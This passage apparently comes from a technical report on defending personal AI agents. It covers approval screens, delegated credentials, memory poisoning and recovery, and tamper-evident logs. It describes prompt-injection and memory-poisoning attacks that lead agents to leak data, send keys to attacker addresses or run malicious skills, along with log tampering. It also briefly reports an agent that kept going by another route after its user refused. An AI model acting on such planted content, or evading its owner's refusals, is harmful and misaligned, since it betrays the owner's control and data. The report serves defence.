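Two other studies from 2026 did test people. In one of them, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 volunteers through social media. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen and decided whether to approve each of 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

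| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the exact details still approved 43.3% of the harmful requests, far more than the models did in Kodathala and colleagues' study. But the people were judging harder requests, because in two-thirds of the harmful ones the problem was in an earlier step, not in the action itself.

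In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. An injection leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. A card like ASU's would describe this action accurately, and the owner's signature would be tied to it, but the owner would have no way of knowing that the file contained more than totals.

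The most successful screen added a sentence explaining that the attachment came from the individual invoices. A separate program produces such sentences by recording where each file came from, much as FIDES labels data. In a test without human participants, this program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, one agent carried out 5.0% of harmful actions, down from 43.3%.

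It is less clear whether arranging the facts this way works better than listing them in a log. After statistical adjustment, the arrangement did 7.9 percentage points better, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The benefit of giving people more information is clearer, but even with the best screen they approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

The second study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day with no attacker involved. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

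People in one group decided on every action and approved the seven unrequested ones 40.3% of the time. In a second group, a language model handled eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the person. It correctly referred all seven unrequested actions, but people then approved them 46.1% of the time.

The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They got an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions, the lowest share of the three groups. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions. They still felt as much in control as the other groups.

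Yan's figures don't show that owners would approve two-thirds of attacks, because some of the unrequested actions were helpful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, for example. Yan also added people to the third group after the random assignment. But a "never" rule blocked every action it covered, so an owner who is sure the agent should never delete anything is better off with that rule than with an approval prompt.

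### Approval fatigue

People in both studies made these mistakes in sessions of roughly 10 to 20 minutes. An owner who sees prompts every day may pay even less attention. An agent that asks too often trains its owner to approve requests by reflex, a problem known as approval fatigue that worries Meta's executives. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, compares this to an attack in which a thief sends repeated login requests until the victim approves one.

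Evidence from everyday use fits this explanation, but it comes mostly from programmers and doesn't measure fatigue directly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through automatically. Some users had switched off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it showed a short command without explaining how it would affect the files.

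Some companies reduce the number of permission prompts by learning from earlier approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or under pressure to finish, so the clicks aren't good evidence that they want the agent to stop asking. One participant had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

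ASU lets an owner approve similar actions in advance, within narrow limits. The recipient, account and files must stay the same, and only a capped amount or free text may vary. The permission expires and has a maximum number of uses. In the simulations, this option helped a fairly attentive owner, because an attempt to change the recipient no longer looked like an ordinary request. With a careless owner, however, attacks of this kind succeeded 70% of the time instead of 30%, because a single careless approval also covered later actions.

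A compromised agent can also keep requesting approval to pressure the owner into giving in. ASU allows one open request per session and three per owner, and locks an agent out after three refusals. Without these limits, the attack always succeeded against the fairly attentive simulated owner. The limits give the attacker fewer chances but don't ensure that the owner reads the card, and the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them in place.

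Asking owners for approval less often helps only if the remaining prompts cover the dangerous actions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated owners who became more careless with each prompt. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the agent never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. In the last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of these policies depends on how quickly owners are assumed to become careless, so the results don't establish how often an agent should ask.

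For a personal agent, it seems best to forbid actions the owner never wants, allow harmless ones without asking, and keep approval prompts for the few in between. ASU needed fewer than one prompt per task on average in AgentDojo, and the simulated approvers completed all 97 tasks. But small permitted actions can add up to a large one, so ASU's default policy also requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes.

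### Showing a third party whose agent it is

A shop or bank that can't see the owner's gateway can't check approvals given there, so it has to find out for itself whose agent it is dealing with and what the agent may do. If the agent logs in with its owner's password, as OpenAI's dots can, the website may not be able to tell the agent from the owner. NIST advises against sharing passwords this way because it is then hard to establish who did what.

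OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, avoids this. Suppose an owner wants the agent to read their calendar. The calendar service asks the owner to log in on its own page and shows what access the agent has requested. If the owner agrees, the service issues an access token that allows only what the agent requested, and the agent sends the token each time it uses the calendar. The access a token allows is called its scope.

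Some signed tokens can name both the owner and the agent. Otsuka and colleagues describe an "actor" field for the agent, which lets the service record that Anna's agent, not Anna, moved a meeting. In one survey they cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This doesn't help when an attacker deceives the agent through prompt injection, because the agent has both the token and the key.

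Scopes are often too broad as well. A bank that sees only a permission to "make payments" cannot tell which bill the owner wanted to pay. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can describe a permission in much more detail, for example as a payment of up to €80 to a particular garage.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the owner sign the details of a purchase, creating a record called a mandate. If the owner is present, they see the shopping cart on a trusted screen and sign it, usually with a key held in their device's hardware. The mandate shows the other parties what the owner agreed to buy.

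If the owner is away, the agent can use an open mandate the owner signed earlier, which contains limits instead of a finished cart. For example, an owner might allow the agent to spend up to €120 on concert tickets from either of two sellers, and the agent could buy them when they go on sale at night. The software checks the purchase against the signed limits, so it would reject a purchase from a third seller even if an email had persuaded the agent to make it.

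Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's published code, and its checks on signed limits rejected every attack they ran. They did find weaknesses around those checks. The sample approval card showed a name chosen by the seller, while the signature covered the seller's identifier, so a misleading name could still deceive the owner. A total budget also worked only if the company using AP2 recorded earlier purchases and added them up.

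A valid mandate also doesn't prove that the purchase is what the owner had in mind, according to an analysis of AP2 by Aviv and colleagues, which Kodathala and colleagues cite. An open mandate for "running shoes under €100" would permit a pair in the wrong size. The more choices an owner leaves to the agent so that it can work alone, the more an attacker can do without exceeding the mandate's limits.

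### Credentials for the agent itself

OAuth tokens usually work only with the service that issued them, but a personal agent may need to deal with a restaurant or another person's agent that has no record of it. One proposal would give each agent its own identifier and a set of signed statements that it can show to anyone.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) builds on two existing standards. A decentralised identifier is made from a public key, and whoever has the matching private key can prove control of it. A verifiable credential is a statement signed by an issuer. For example, an owner could sign a statement that the holder of a particular identifier may book restaurant tables for them until the end of the month. The restaurant would check the owner's signature, the holder's signature proving control of the identifier, the date and a public register of cancelled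 credentials.

Ramil and colleagues also want the identity to cover the agent's model and its measured behaviour, so that others notice if someone secretly replaces the model. Many consumer agents could fail this check even when nobody has tampered with them, because companies update their models often and Anthropic has passed some requests from one model to another.

Even a perfect credential is little help in predicting what an agent will do next. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input. An agent that has just read a malicious email also still has its genuine credential, so the restaurant can rely on the credential only to show what the owner has authorised.

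### Expiry, revocation and sub-agents

Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft. If an agent needs access for ten minutes to book a flight, a token that expires after ten minutes will be useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. NIST notes that many agents instead carry long-lived keys, often stored unprotected in settings files.

Owners also need to be able to revoke access before it expires. But a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The service can check with the issuer on each request, which takes time, or use tokens that last only a few minutes.

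Delegation becomes harder to control when an agent hands part of a task to another agent, called a sub-agent. A travel agent might use one sub-agent to search for hotels and another to compare trains. Neither needs the owner's credit card. Otsuka and colleagues state the rule that each step must narrow the permissions and never widen them:

sub-agent's permissions ⊆ agent's permissions ⊆ permissions the owner granted

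The hotel service would have to check this whole chain to know that the owner's authority extends to the sub-agent. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth works well for a single step but has no established way to verify longer chains. According to NIST, people working on a specification called Transaction Tokens are exploring how to pass the original permission along such a chain and reduce it at each step.

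If an owner cancels the travel agent's access but its sub-agents have separate tokens, the sub-agents may carry on booking. Cancelling a permission should therefore cancel every token derived from it, and a sub-agent's token should expire no later than the permission it came from.

Narrow permissions don't stop harmless steps from adding up to a harmful result. For example, one sub-agent may be allowed to read the owner's calendar and another to post a restaurant review, but together they could tell the public when the owner's home is empty. Surapani and colleagues name how to limit such combinations as one of the two main unresolved gaps in authorising agents.

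### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked for advice on these problems in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The NCCoE asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to connect its identity to a person who approves its actions, and how to revoke its keys. It also asked how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

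The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Companies and standards groups had also answered a separate NIST request about securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that several of them, including Okta and Cloudflare, wanted agents to have their own credentials, limited authority and revocation at machine speed. The respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing identity guidelines were a good foundation but did not fully cover agents.

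NIST finished part of this work in September, when it published final guidelines on protecting access tokens (NIST, 2026). They cover issuing, checking and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*), but they are written for government agencies and cloud providers. In October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a follow-up to its August article on agent identity.

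The project on agents themselves is at an earlier stage. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), the centre has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more. It plans to demonstrate working systems and eventually publish a practical guide.

The February paper limits the first phase to agents inside organisations, where administrators can control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves agents that serve individuals for a possible later phase. Personal agents are harder because a shop can't control which agent a customer uses. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at agent credentials tied to the user's identity, but NIST said in August that this work was at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is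 also easy.

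## Lasting takeover through memory and settings

A takeover requires control that outlasts the session, whereas getting an agent to send one wrong email hijacks only that action. The test is whether the attacker still influences what the agent does in a new session with nothing hostile in it. The amount of harm doesn't determine whether an attack is a takeover, since a single hijacked payment can empty an account, while a takeover may do nothing for weeks.

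TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page where invisible text names a company as the official provider of emergency travel bookings, and saves this as a useful fact. A month later the owner's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that company. A filter on that day's messages would find nothing wrong, because the request is genuine and the assistant read the hostile page a month earlier. This delay is why *PerMIT* (2026), which proposes a defence for agent memory, considers single-turn protection insufficient.

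An attacker can also spread an instruction over several memories. *Case Study* (2026), published by Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, gives an example with two stored notes, one about gathering financial data in one place and the other about copying such collections to an outside backup. Each note seems sensible alone, but together they cause the agent to leak the data when it next prepares a financial report.

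### Why an agent that learns is exposed

An OpenClaw agent can edit its own settings and memory files, so one successful injection can change the text that every later session starts with. Owners want the agent to have this ability so it can learn, for example, that they have moved house or prefer morning flights. But the agent learns many of these facts from emails and web pages, which strangers can also write.

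*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, traces the failure to the moment the agent saves an untrusted observation as trusted state. Checking stored memories later is hard. According to *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), a planted memory looks harmless until something activates it, and the agent has usually rewritten it in its own words, so it reads like any other note.

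An attacker can keep control of an agent through its settings as well as its memory. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warns of hidden instructions that change an agent's memory, and also lists new access permissions, scheduled tasks and tools that remain permanently approved. An owner who looks only for malware would miss all of these.

### What the agent believes, whom it trusts and what it can do

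*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's lasting state into three parts: knowledge, identity and capability. Knowledge is what the agent believes, which OpenClaw stores in `MEMORY.md`. Identity is whom the agent trusts and how it behaves, as set in files such as `SOUL.md` and `USER.md`. Capability is what the agent can do, which depends on its skills.

Tests published in April 2026 used a live OpenClaw agent with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and the files on a Mac Mini. They covered 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing the owner's passport scan to a stranger or cancelling every customer's subscription. Each model faced 88 cases, 12 without poisoning and 76 with it, and the results are averages over five runs. In most cases, one session planted false content and a later session triggered it with an ordinary-sounding request.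 An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

| Model | Knowledge poisoned | Identity poisoned | Capability poisoned | Nothing poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 26.7% |

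In one knowledge case, the attacker had the agent record a false habit of refunding customers. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued a batch of them without checking first. Without the false record, it had treated the same request as unusual and asked for confirmation.

In an identity case, the attacker added an address to the owner's profile as the owner's backup location. When asked to back up some settings, the agent uploaded login keys to that address. It still treated the keys as sensitive but considered the destination authorised. Wang and colleagues point out that this kind of poisoning is harder to detect because no outside record shows which backup site an owner prefers, whereas Stripe's records would contradict an invented refund habit.

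In the capability case, the owner installs a malicious skill. The skill looked up internet addresses as promised, while a hidden script deleted the agent's workspace. Opus 4.6 followed harmful instructions in a skill's written description in only 3.3% of runs, but it ran harmful scripts every time, because a model's caution is little help when it doesn't read the script.

The false memories and trusted addresses arrived as chat messages, so the attacker could already talk to the agent as its owner does. The results show how strongly planted content affects an agent, but not how often a stranger's email would succeed in planting it. Half the knowledge cases also planted and used the false context within one conversation, which isn't a takeover. But when a false fact was already in `MEMORY.md` at the start of a new session, the agents took the harmful action in 90.8% of runs on average.

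Written warnings helped only partly. Poisoning succeeded 87.7% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, averaged across the three kinds. Adding safety principles to `AGENTS.md` reduced this to 59.9%. A skill containing a checklist for risky actions reduced it to about 30% when loaded at the start of each session, but only to 77.0% when merely installed. Wang and colleagues counted every request for confirmation as a successful defence, so the results don't measure how many needless questions the checklist would cause.

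### False memories stored without the owner noticing

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tested an attack by someone who had only the owner's email address. The attacker tried to plant a false memory in the agent by sending one hostile email, which arrived among harmless ones. The agent read the inbox either because the owner had asked for a summary or during a scheduled background check. The researchers measured whether the agent stored the false memory, whether its visible reply revealed this, and whether the memory changed its answer to a related question in a new session.

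A model trained for the purpose wrote the emails. It had one attempt per case and received no feedback from the target. These are the results for three of the six models, on 56 cases that the attacker had not trained on:

| Model and situation | False memory stored | Reply gave nothing away | Stored, unnoticed and later effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4, owner asked | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
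| Claude Sonnet 4.6, background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, owner asked | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, background | 94.6% | 94.6% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, owner asked | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

MiniMax-M2.5 accepted almost every false memory, but its replies often showed that it had done so, because the model tends to include its working. Agents that report only results gave their owners less chance to notice a false memory.

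Older attacks written by hand never got GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 to store anything. The new attack's success rates should be read with some caution. Of 200 candidate cases, the researchers kept only the 108 in which the false memory was known to change the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, so the benchmark's results in the last column are higher than they would be for false memories in general. The emails also started in the inbox, so they didn't have to pass a spam filter.

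Three existing defences did poorly. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 91.6% of the emails. SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, stored the false memory in 49.1% of cases. AgentDoG, which reviews everything the agent did, missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software.

Asking the agent to report what it had checked and which actions it had taken worked much better. With this request from the owner, the attack's rate of complete success against GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, and against Sonnet 4.6 it fell from 48.2% to 23.2%. The replies are longer to read, however, and GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the owner has to notice the entry in the report and delete it. The test covered only tasks the owner had asked for, and a background check may produce no message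 at all.

### Settings the agent cannot write

An owner can keep the agent's rules, permissions and trusted contacts in files that the agent can read but not change. Software outside the agent has to enforce this, because an agent that can run any command as its owner can unlock its own files. IMDA recommends the same separation for the off switch, limits on outgoing connections and logging.

A real lock would work even if the attacker completely deceived the model, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured one. How much a lock would restrict the agent depends on what the owner locks. `USER.md` can contain both a taste for vegetarian food and the address for backups, and locking the whole file would stop the agent from recording new preferences there. It makes more sense to let the agent record tastes and habits freely and to keep any destination for money or private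 data in the protected settings.

Locking an agent's settings doesn't protect its memory. The false refund habit would work without changing the settings, unless a protected rule required approval for every batch of refunds.

### Owner approval for memory changes

Wang and colleagues tested a rule that the agent must show its owner any lasting change and wait for approval before writing it. The share of attacks that changed a file fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate updates that went through also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2% depending on the model. They conclude that the agents couldn't tell good changes from bad ones, and that the rule effectively stopped them from learning.

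The second conclusion may be too pessimistic. The researchers checked whether the files had changed, but under the rule the agent had to propose a change and wait. Many of the missing updates may only have needed the owner's approval. In that case, the owner would have to answer a prompt for almost everything the agent learns, which is still a lot for an agent meant to pick up dozens of small preferences. The rule was also just text in `AGENTS.md`, one of the files an attacker might change.

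Ordinary software can enforce the wait. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, can keep a new entry inactive until a person has compared it with what is already stored. Forcepoint proposes giving each memory a risk score to reduce the number of prompts. According to TechRadar, bank details, security contacts and wording meant to shape future behaviour would raise the score, and a contradiction with an existing memory would go to the owner for confirmation. An agent could then learn a favourite restaurant without asking but would ask about a new bank account. However, it would also store a plausible false fact without asking if the score was low.

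### A recorded source for every memory

If the runtime records where each memory came from, it can limit what the agent does with that memory without anyone having to judge whether it looks malicious. For example, the agent can use a fact from a stranger's email in a draft but can't make a payment based on it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* argues that this limit must stay with a memory even after the agent summarises or rewrites it.

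Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured the effect and the cost on six current models. Each acted as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions and read documents containing 150 planted items in total over five runs. In one condition the model saw a label showing whether each memory was trusted. In another, the runtime also enforced the labels, so that an untrusted memory could not lead to a payment or a message unless the user confirmed it. The last column comes from runs without planted items:

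| Model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests done correctly without involving the user, labels shown only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 75% |

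Labels alone were enough for models that followed them, but an owner can't know in advance whether the next model update will follow them. With enforcement, attacks succeeded only when the simulated user approved them. That user approved one bad request in ten. When it approved half instead, attacks on Llama succeeded 15.3% of the time.

Under enforcement and without an attacker, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% with no defence. Each genuine fact from outside, such as a supplier's new account number, required one exchange with the user the first time the agent needed it. After that, the runtime treated the fact as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts the agent relies on, not the number of tasks, which is reasonable for an agent that works for the same person for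 years.

Surprisingly, the careful models asked the user more repeat questions when labels were shown but not enforced. To save space, the agent's memory regularly merged entries on the same topic, and a merged entry got the trust level of its least trusted part. When the user's statement was merged with a stranger's, the result counted as untrusted, so the model asked the user again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 concerned something the user had already told it. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted entries with untrusted ones.

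The planted texts were simple and were not adapted to the defence. As with FIDES, cleverer wording would not get past the enforced rules directly, but it might persuade a person to confirm a false memory. The simulated user also always knew the right answer, whereas a real owner might look up the supplier's account number in the same fraudulent email.

### Expiry

Making memories expire limits how long an attacker can wait. In Motwani's test, untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions. A simpler version that deleted only the raw text returned by tools made no difference, because the model's own notes survived.

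The drawback is that the agent can lose facts it rarely needs. With sources enforced and no attacker, the agent failed to find a detail in between 1% and 7% of requests, partly because the detail had expired and partly because some models had never saved it. Confirmed facts did not expire. A personal agent would therefore lose a note from a school's email by the time the same event came round a year later, unless the owner had confirmed it.

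When agents save information, they also need to save any time limit that came with it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with payment instructions valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the account but not the date, so it treats the instructions as permanent, and payment for a July invoice goes to the wrong account.

### Restoring a clean copy

Restoring an earlier copy of the memory and settings removes everything an attacker has added since the copy was made, including entries that nobody has found. It also removes everything the agent has learned about its owner in that time. If the false memory was planted earlier than anyone realised, the restored copy may still contain it.

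Microsoft advises owners to back up OpenClaw's workspace folder, which holds the agent's working state but not its credentials. A backup of the whole OpenClaw folder is easier to restore but includes tokens that a thief may have copied. Microsoft also recommends reinstalling regularly, even when nothing seems wrong.

Deleting only the bad memories preserves more, but agents do it unreliably. Chen and colleagues asked agents to clean up their poisoned memories without telling them which entries were false. The agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of cases, but they both removed it and kept every memory they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. The result depended on the whole system. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, OpenClaw fully repaired 93.3% of cases, while Hermes, another agent, repaired 24.0%.

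Recording the source of each memory makes selective repair much easier. When Motwani withdrew every hostile document at the end of a run, no planted items remained in the memories labelled by source. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained. Motwani did not measure how many good memories were also deleted, but some would have been, because the labels covered everything the agent noted in the same session. The recovery tool in *memorywire* can also delete by source, and it lets the owner preview and undo the deletions.

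Neither method corrects what the agent has already done with a false memory. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which the same error had spread to a raw observation, a note based on it and a stored answer. Deleting all three did not restore the right answer, which the agent found only after repeating the lookup and the steps that depended on it. Similarly, an owner who deletes a false payee should check for payments already scheduled to that payee.

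The restore function needs protection too. *Always-On Agents* lists rollback as something attackers can exploit. An attacker who could trigger a restore might, for example, bring back a permission the owner had cancelled.

### The order of recovery

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* covers stopping the agent, replacing its credentials and examining what happened, but has no step for restoring memory or identity files. Microsoft's advice on rebuilding fills that gap. Together with the lessons from the agents that accepted an impostor as their owner, they suggest this order:

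1. Stop the agent. The owner shuts down the gateway, closes any access from the internet and restricts who can message the agent. Scheduled tasks must stop too, or the agent may act again during the repair. The owner keeps the logs and a copy of the altered files as evidence.
2. Revoke credentials. The owner replaces the gateway's password or token, then those of any remote devices, chat accounts, model providers and connected services. IMDA advises doing this immediately after any abnormal behaviour. The owner should do this from a device and a mailbox that the agent can't reach.
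3. Restore. The owner reinstalls the software, restores the memory and settings from before the attack, and reviews skills, scheduled tasks and permanent approvals. OpenClaw recommends looking for recent changes that widened access and running its security audit again.
4. Verify the owner again. The owner logs in with a passkey, removes unknown devices and links the chat accounts afresh. Only then should the agent get its services back, preferably one at a time.

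Revoking credentials before restoring stops a thief with a stolen token from altering the clean copy. The last step matters because a restored agent may still be linked to an account that the attacker controls. If the attacker may also have registered a passkey, the owner needs to follow the account recovery procedure before step 2.

### When a clone's owner has changed their mind

Suppose a nutrition coach's clone has spent three years advising clients to skip breakfast. The coach then reads new research and now recommends eating it. This update looks just like an attack, because a new statement contradicts hundreds of old memories and would change every future answer. Forcepoint's contradiction check would hold back the new statement, and a comparison with the coach's earlier writing would make it seem even less authentic.

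The clone can't tell from the content alone whether a change of opinion is genuine, because people do reverse their opinions. It has to rely on who made the change and how. A statement the coach makes after logging in with a passkey should replace the old view, even if it sounds out of character. A newsletter or video under the coach's name is a good reason for the clone to ask the coach, but it should not be enough to replace the old view, since it may be forged, and even a real one may contain a joke or describe somebody else's opinion.

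Until the coach answers, the clone will defend advice its owner has abandoned. It could instead tell clients that the advice is under review, but then anyone who can forge a newsletter can silence it on that subject. The delay hardly matters for harmless topics, but temporary silence is probably less risky than outdated medical or financial advice.

Restoring an old copy of the clone can also erase the coach's genuine changes of opinion. If an attacker poisons the clone in June and the coach restores a copy from January, the clone will recommend skipping breakfast again. The company running the clone should keep confirmed changes of opinion in a separate dated record that the clone can't edit, and reapply the genuine ones after a restore. The record should also keep the old view, so the clone can explain to a returning client why the advice is different.

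Even a confirmed change may come from a thief with the coach's phone or from the coach acting under threat. Delaying major reversals by a day, as with payments to new recipients, would give the coach or a trusted colleague time to object.

Gradual drift is harder to catch because no single entry contradicts the last one. Every few months, the coach could have the clone answer the same twenty questions and compare the answers with the last set they approved. This takes some of the time the clone was meant to save, and the coach still has to judge whether each difference comes from an error, an attack or a change in the coach's own opinion.

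## Encrypted and tamper-evident audit logs

To restore a clean copy of an agent, its owner has to know when the attack began. The best evidence is usually the audit log, a record of what the agent read and did. But Ma and Tsudik write in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) that an experienced attacker often targets the logging system first, and that the entries from just before the break-in are the natural ones to delete.

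### Secrecy, integrity, completeness and truthfulness

Suppose an agent has emailed a contract to the wrong person, and the owner opens the log to find out why. A stranger may have read the log, somebody may have altered the entry, the agent may never have made one, or the entry may be intact but false. Each failure needs its own remedy:

| Property | Meaning | What can provide it |
|---|---|---|
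| Secrecy | Only permitted people can read the log | Encryption |
| Integrity | Nobody can change, remove or reorder entries without detection | Hash chains, keyed tags and outside witnesses |
| Completeness | Every relevant action has an entry | A recorder that every action must pass through, and comparison with other people's records |
| Truthfulness | The entries match what happened | Records from a party that observed the effect |

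Encrypting a log only keeps it secret. An attacker who can't read the log can still delete it or replace it with an older copy. If the log uses public-key encryption, the attacker can also add fake entries, because anyone can encrypt with the public key. A log can also be tamper-evident without being secret. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that reveals changes to its entries but leaves encryption and access control to whoever uses it.

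Logs lose entries even without an attack. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that two programs writing to the same log at once silently lost 9.66% of records, and eight lost 31.32%. An agent that runs several tools in parallel could lose entries the same way unless a single program writes the log. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records of coding agents' runs and classified 33 as misleading. In some, the software around the model had dropped part of the model's output. In others, it had stored its own text as if the model had written it.

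### The files most agents keep

Most OpenClaw-style agents keep their log in a simple text file, and Pirch and colleagues warn that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite it. In their tests, an attacker who could only send messages to the agent tampered with the log files of OpenClaw, NemoClaw and even IronClaw, whose developers made security their main goal. The attack failed only against Nanobot. They counted an attack as successful if any of up to three attempts on an agent worked.

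Encrypting these files would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need to read them. Ordinary operating systems protect logs with permissions that let a program add lines but not change old ones. Pirch and colleagues recommend the same for agents, with only the runtime allowed to write. This stops a hostile skill from tampering with the log, but an attacker who gains administrator rights can remove the restriction.

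For their own measurements, the researchers monitored file changes and network connections from the operating system's kernel instead of relying on the agents' logs, because an agent might undo a change before anyone looked.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes changes visible by linking each entry to all the earlier ones. If *m*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, its hash is

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ)

where *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose somebody edits entry 12 to change the recipient of an email. The entry no longer matches *h*₁₂, and correcting *h*₁₂ makes *h*₁₃ wrong, and so on to the end. To check the log, a program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

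The formula contains no secret, however, so an attacker who can write to the file can edit entry 12 and recompute every hash from there on. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a hash-chained log for robots, points out that an attacker can also delete the whole log or replace it with a new chain. A hash chain therefore protects only the entries up to the last hash that somebody else has kept. If the owner's phone has a copy of *h*₃₀, any change to the first 30 entries will produce a hash that doesn't match the copy.

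### Erasing the key after each entry

In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a way to protect old entries even when the attacker controls the machine that wrote them. They called the property forward integrity. It relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only someone with a secret key can compute or check. Schneier and Kelsey combined this idea with a hash chain, as they explain in Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). In simplified form, it works like this:

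1. Before the log starts, the agent's machine shares a secret key, *k*₁, with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each entry, the agent's machine extends the hash chain and computes the tag *t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ).
3. It derives the next key, *k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ).
4. It erases *k*ᵢ.

A hash function is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Someone who steals *k*₄₀ can therefore compute *k*₄₁ but not *k*₃₉. The trusted machine still has *k*₁, so it can compute every key and check every tag.

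Schneier and Kelsey also derive a separate encryption key for each entry from *k*ᵢ and erase it after use, so a later attacker can't read the old entries either. The protection depends on the machine really erasing its keys. This is a strong assumption for an agent on a rented virtual machine, where a memory snapshot might preserve an old key.

### A takeover at entry 40

Suppose a log has 60 entries, and an attacker seizes the agent's machine while it is writing entry 40. The outcome depends on which keys the machine still has:

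| Entries | Can the attacker compute the key? | Can the attacker forge them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 39 | No | Not without detection, if someone checks every tag |
| 40 | Only if the machine has not yet erased *k*₄₀ | Possibly |
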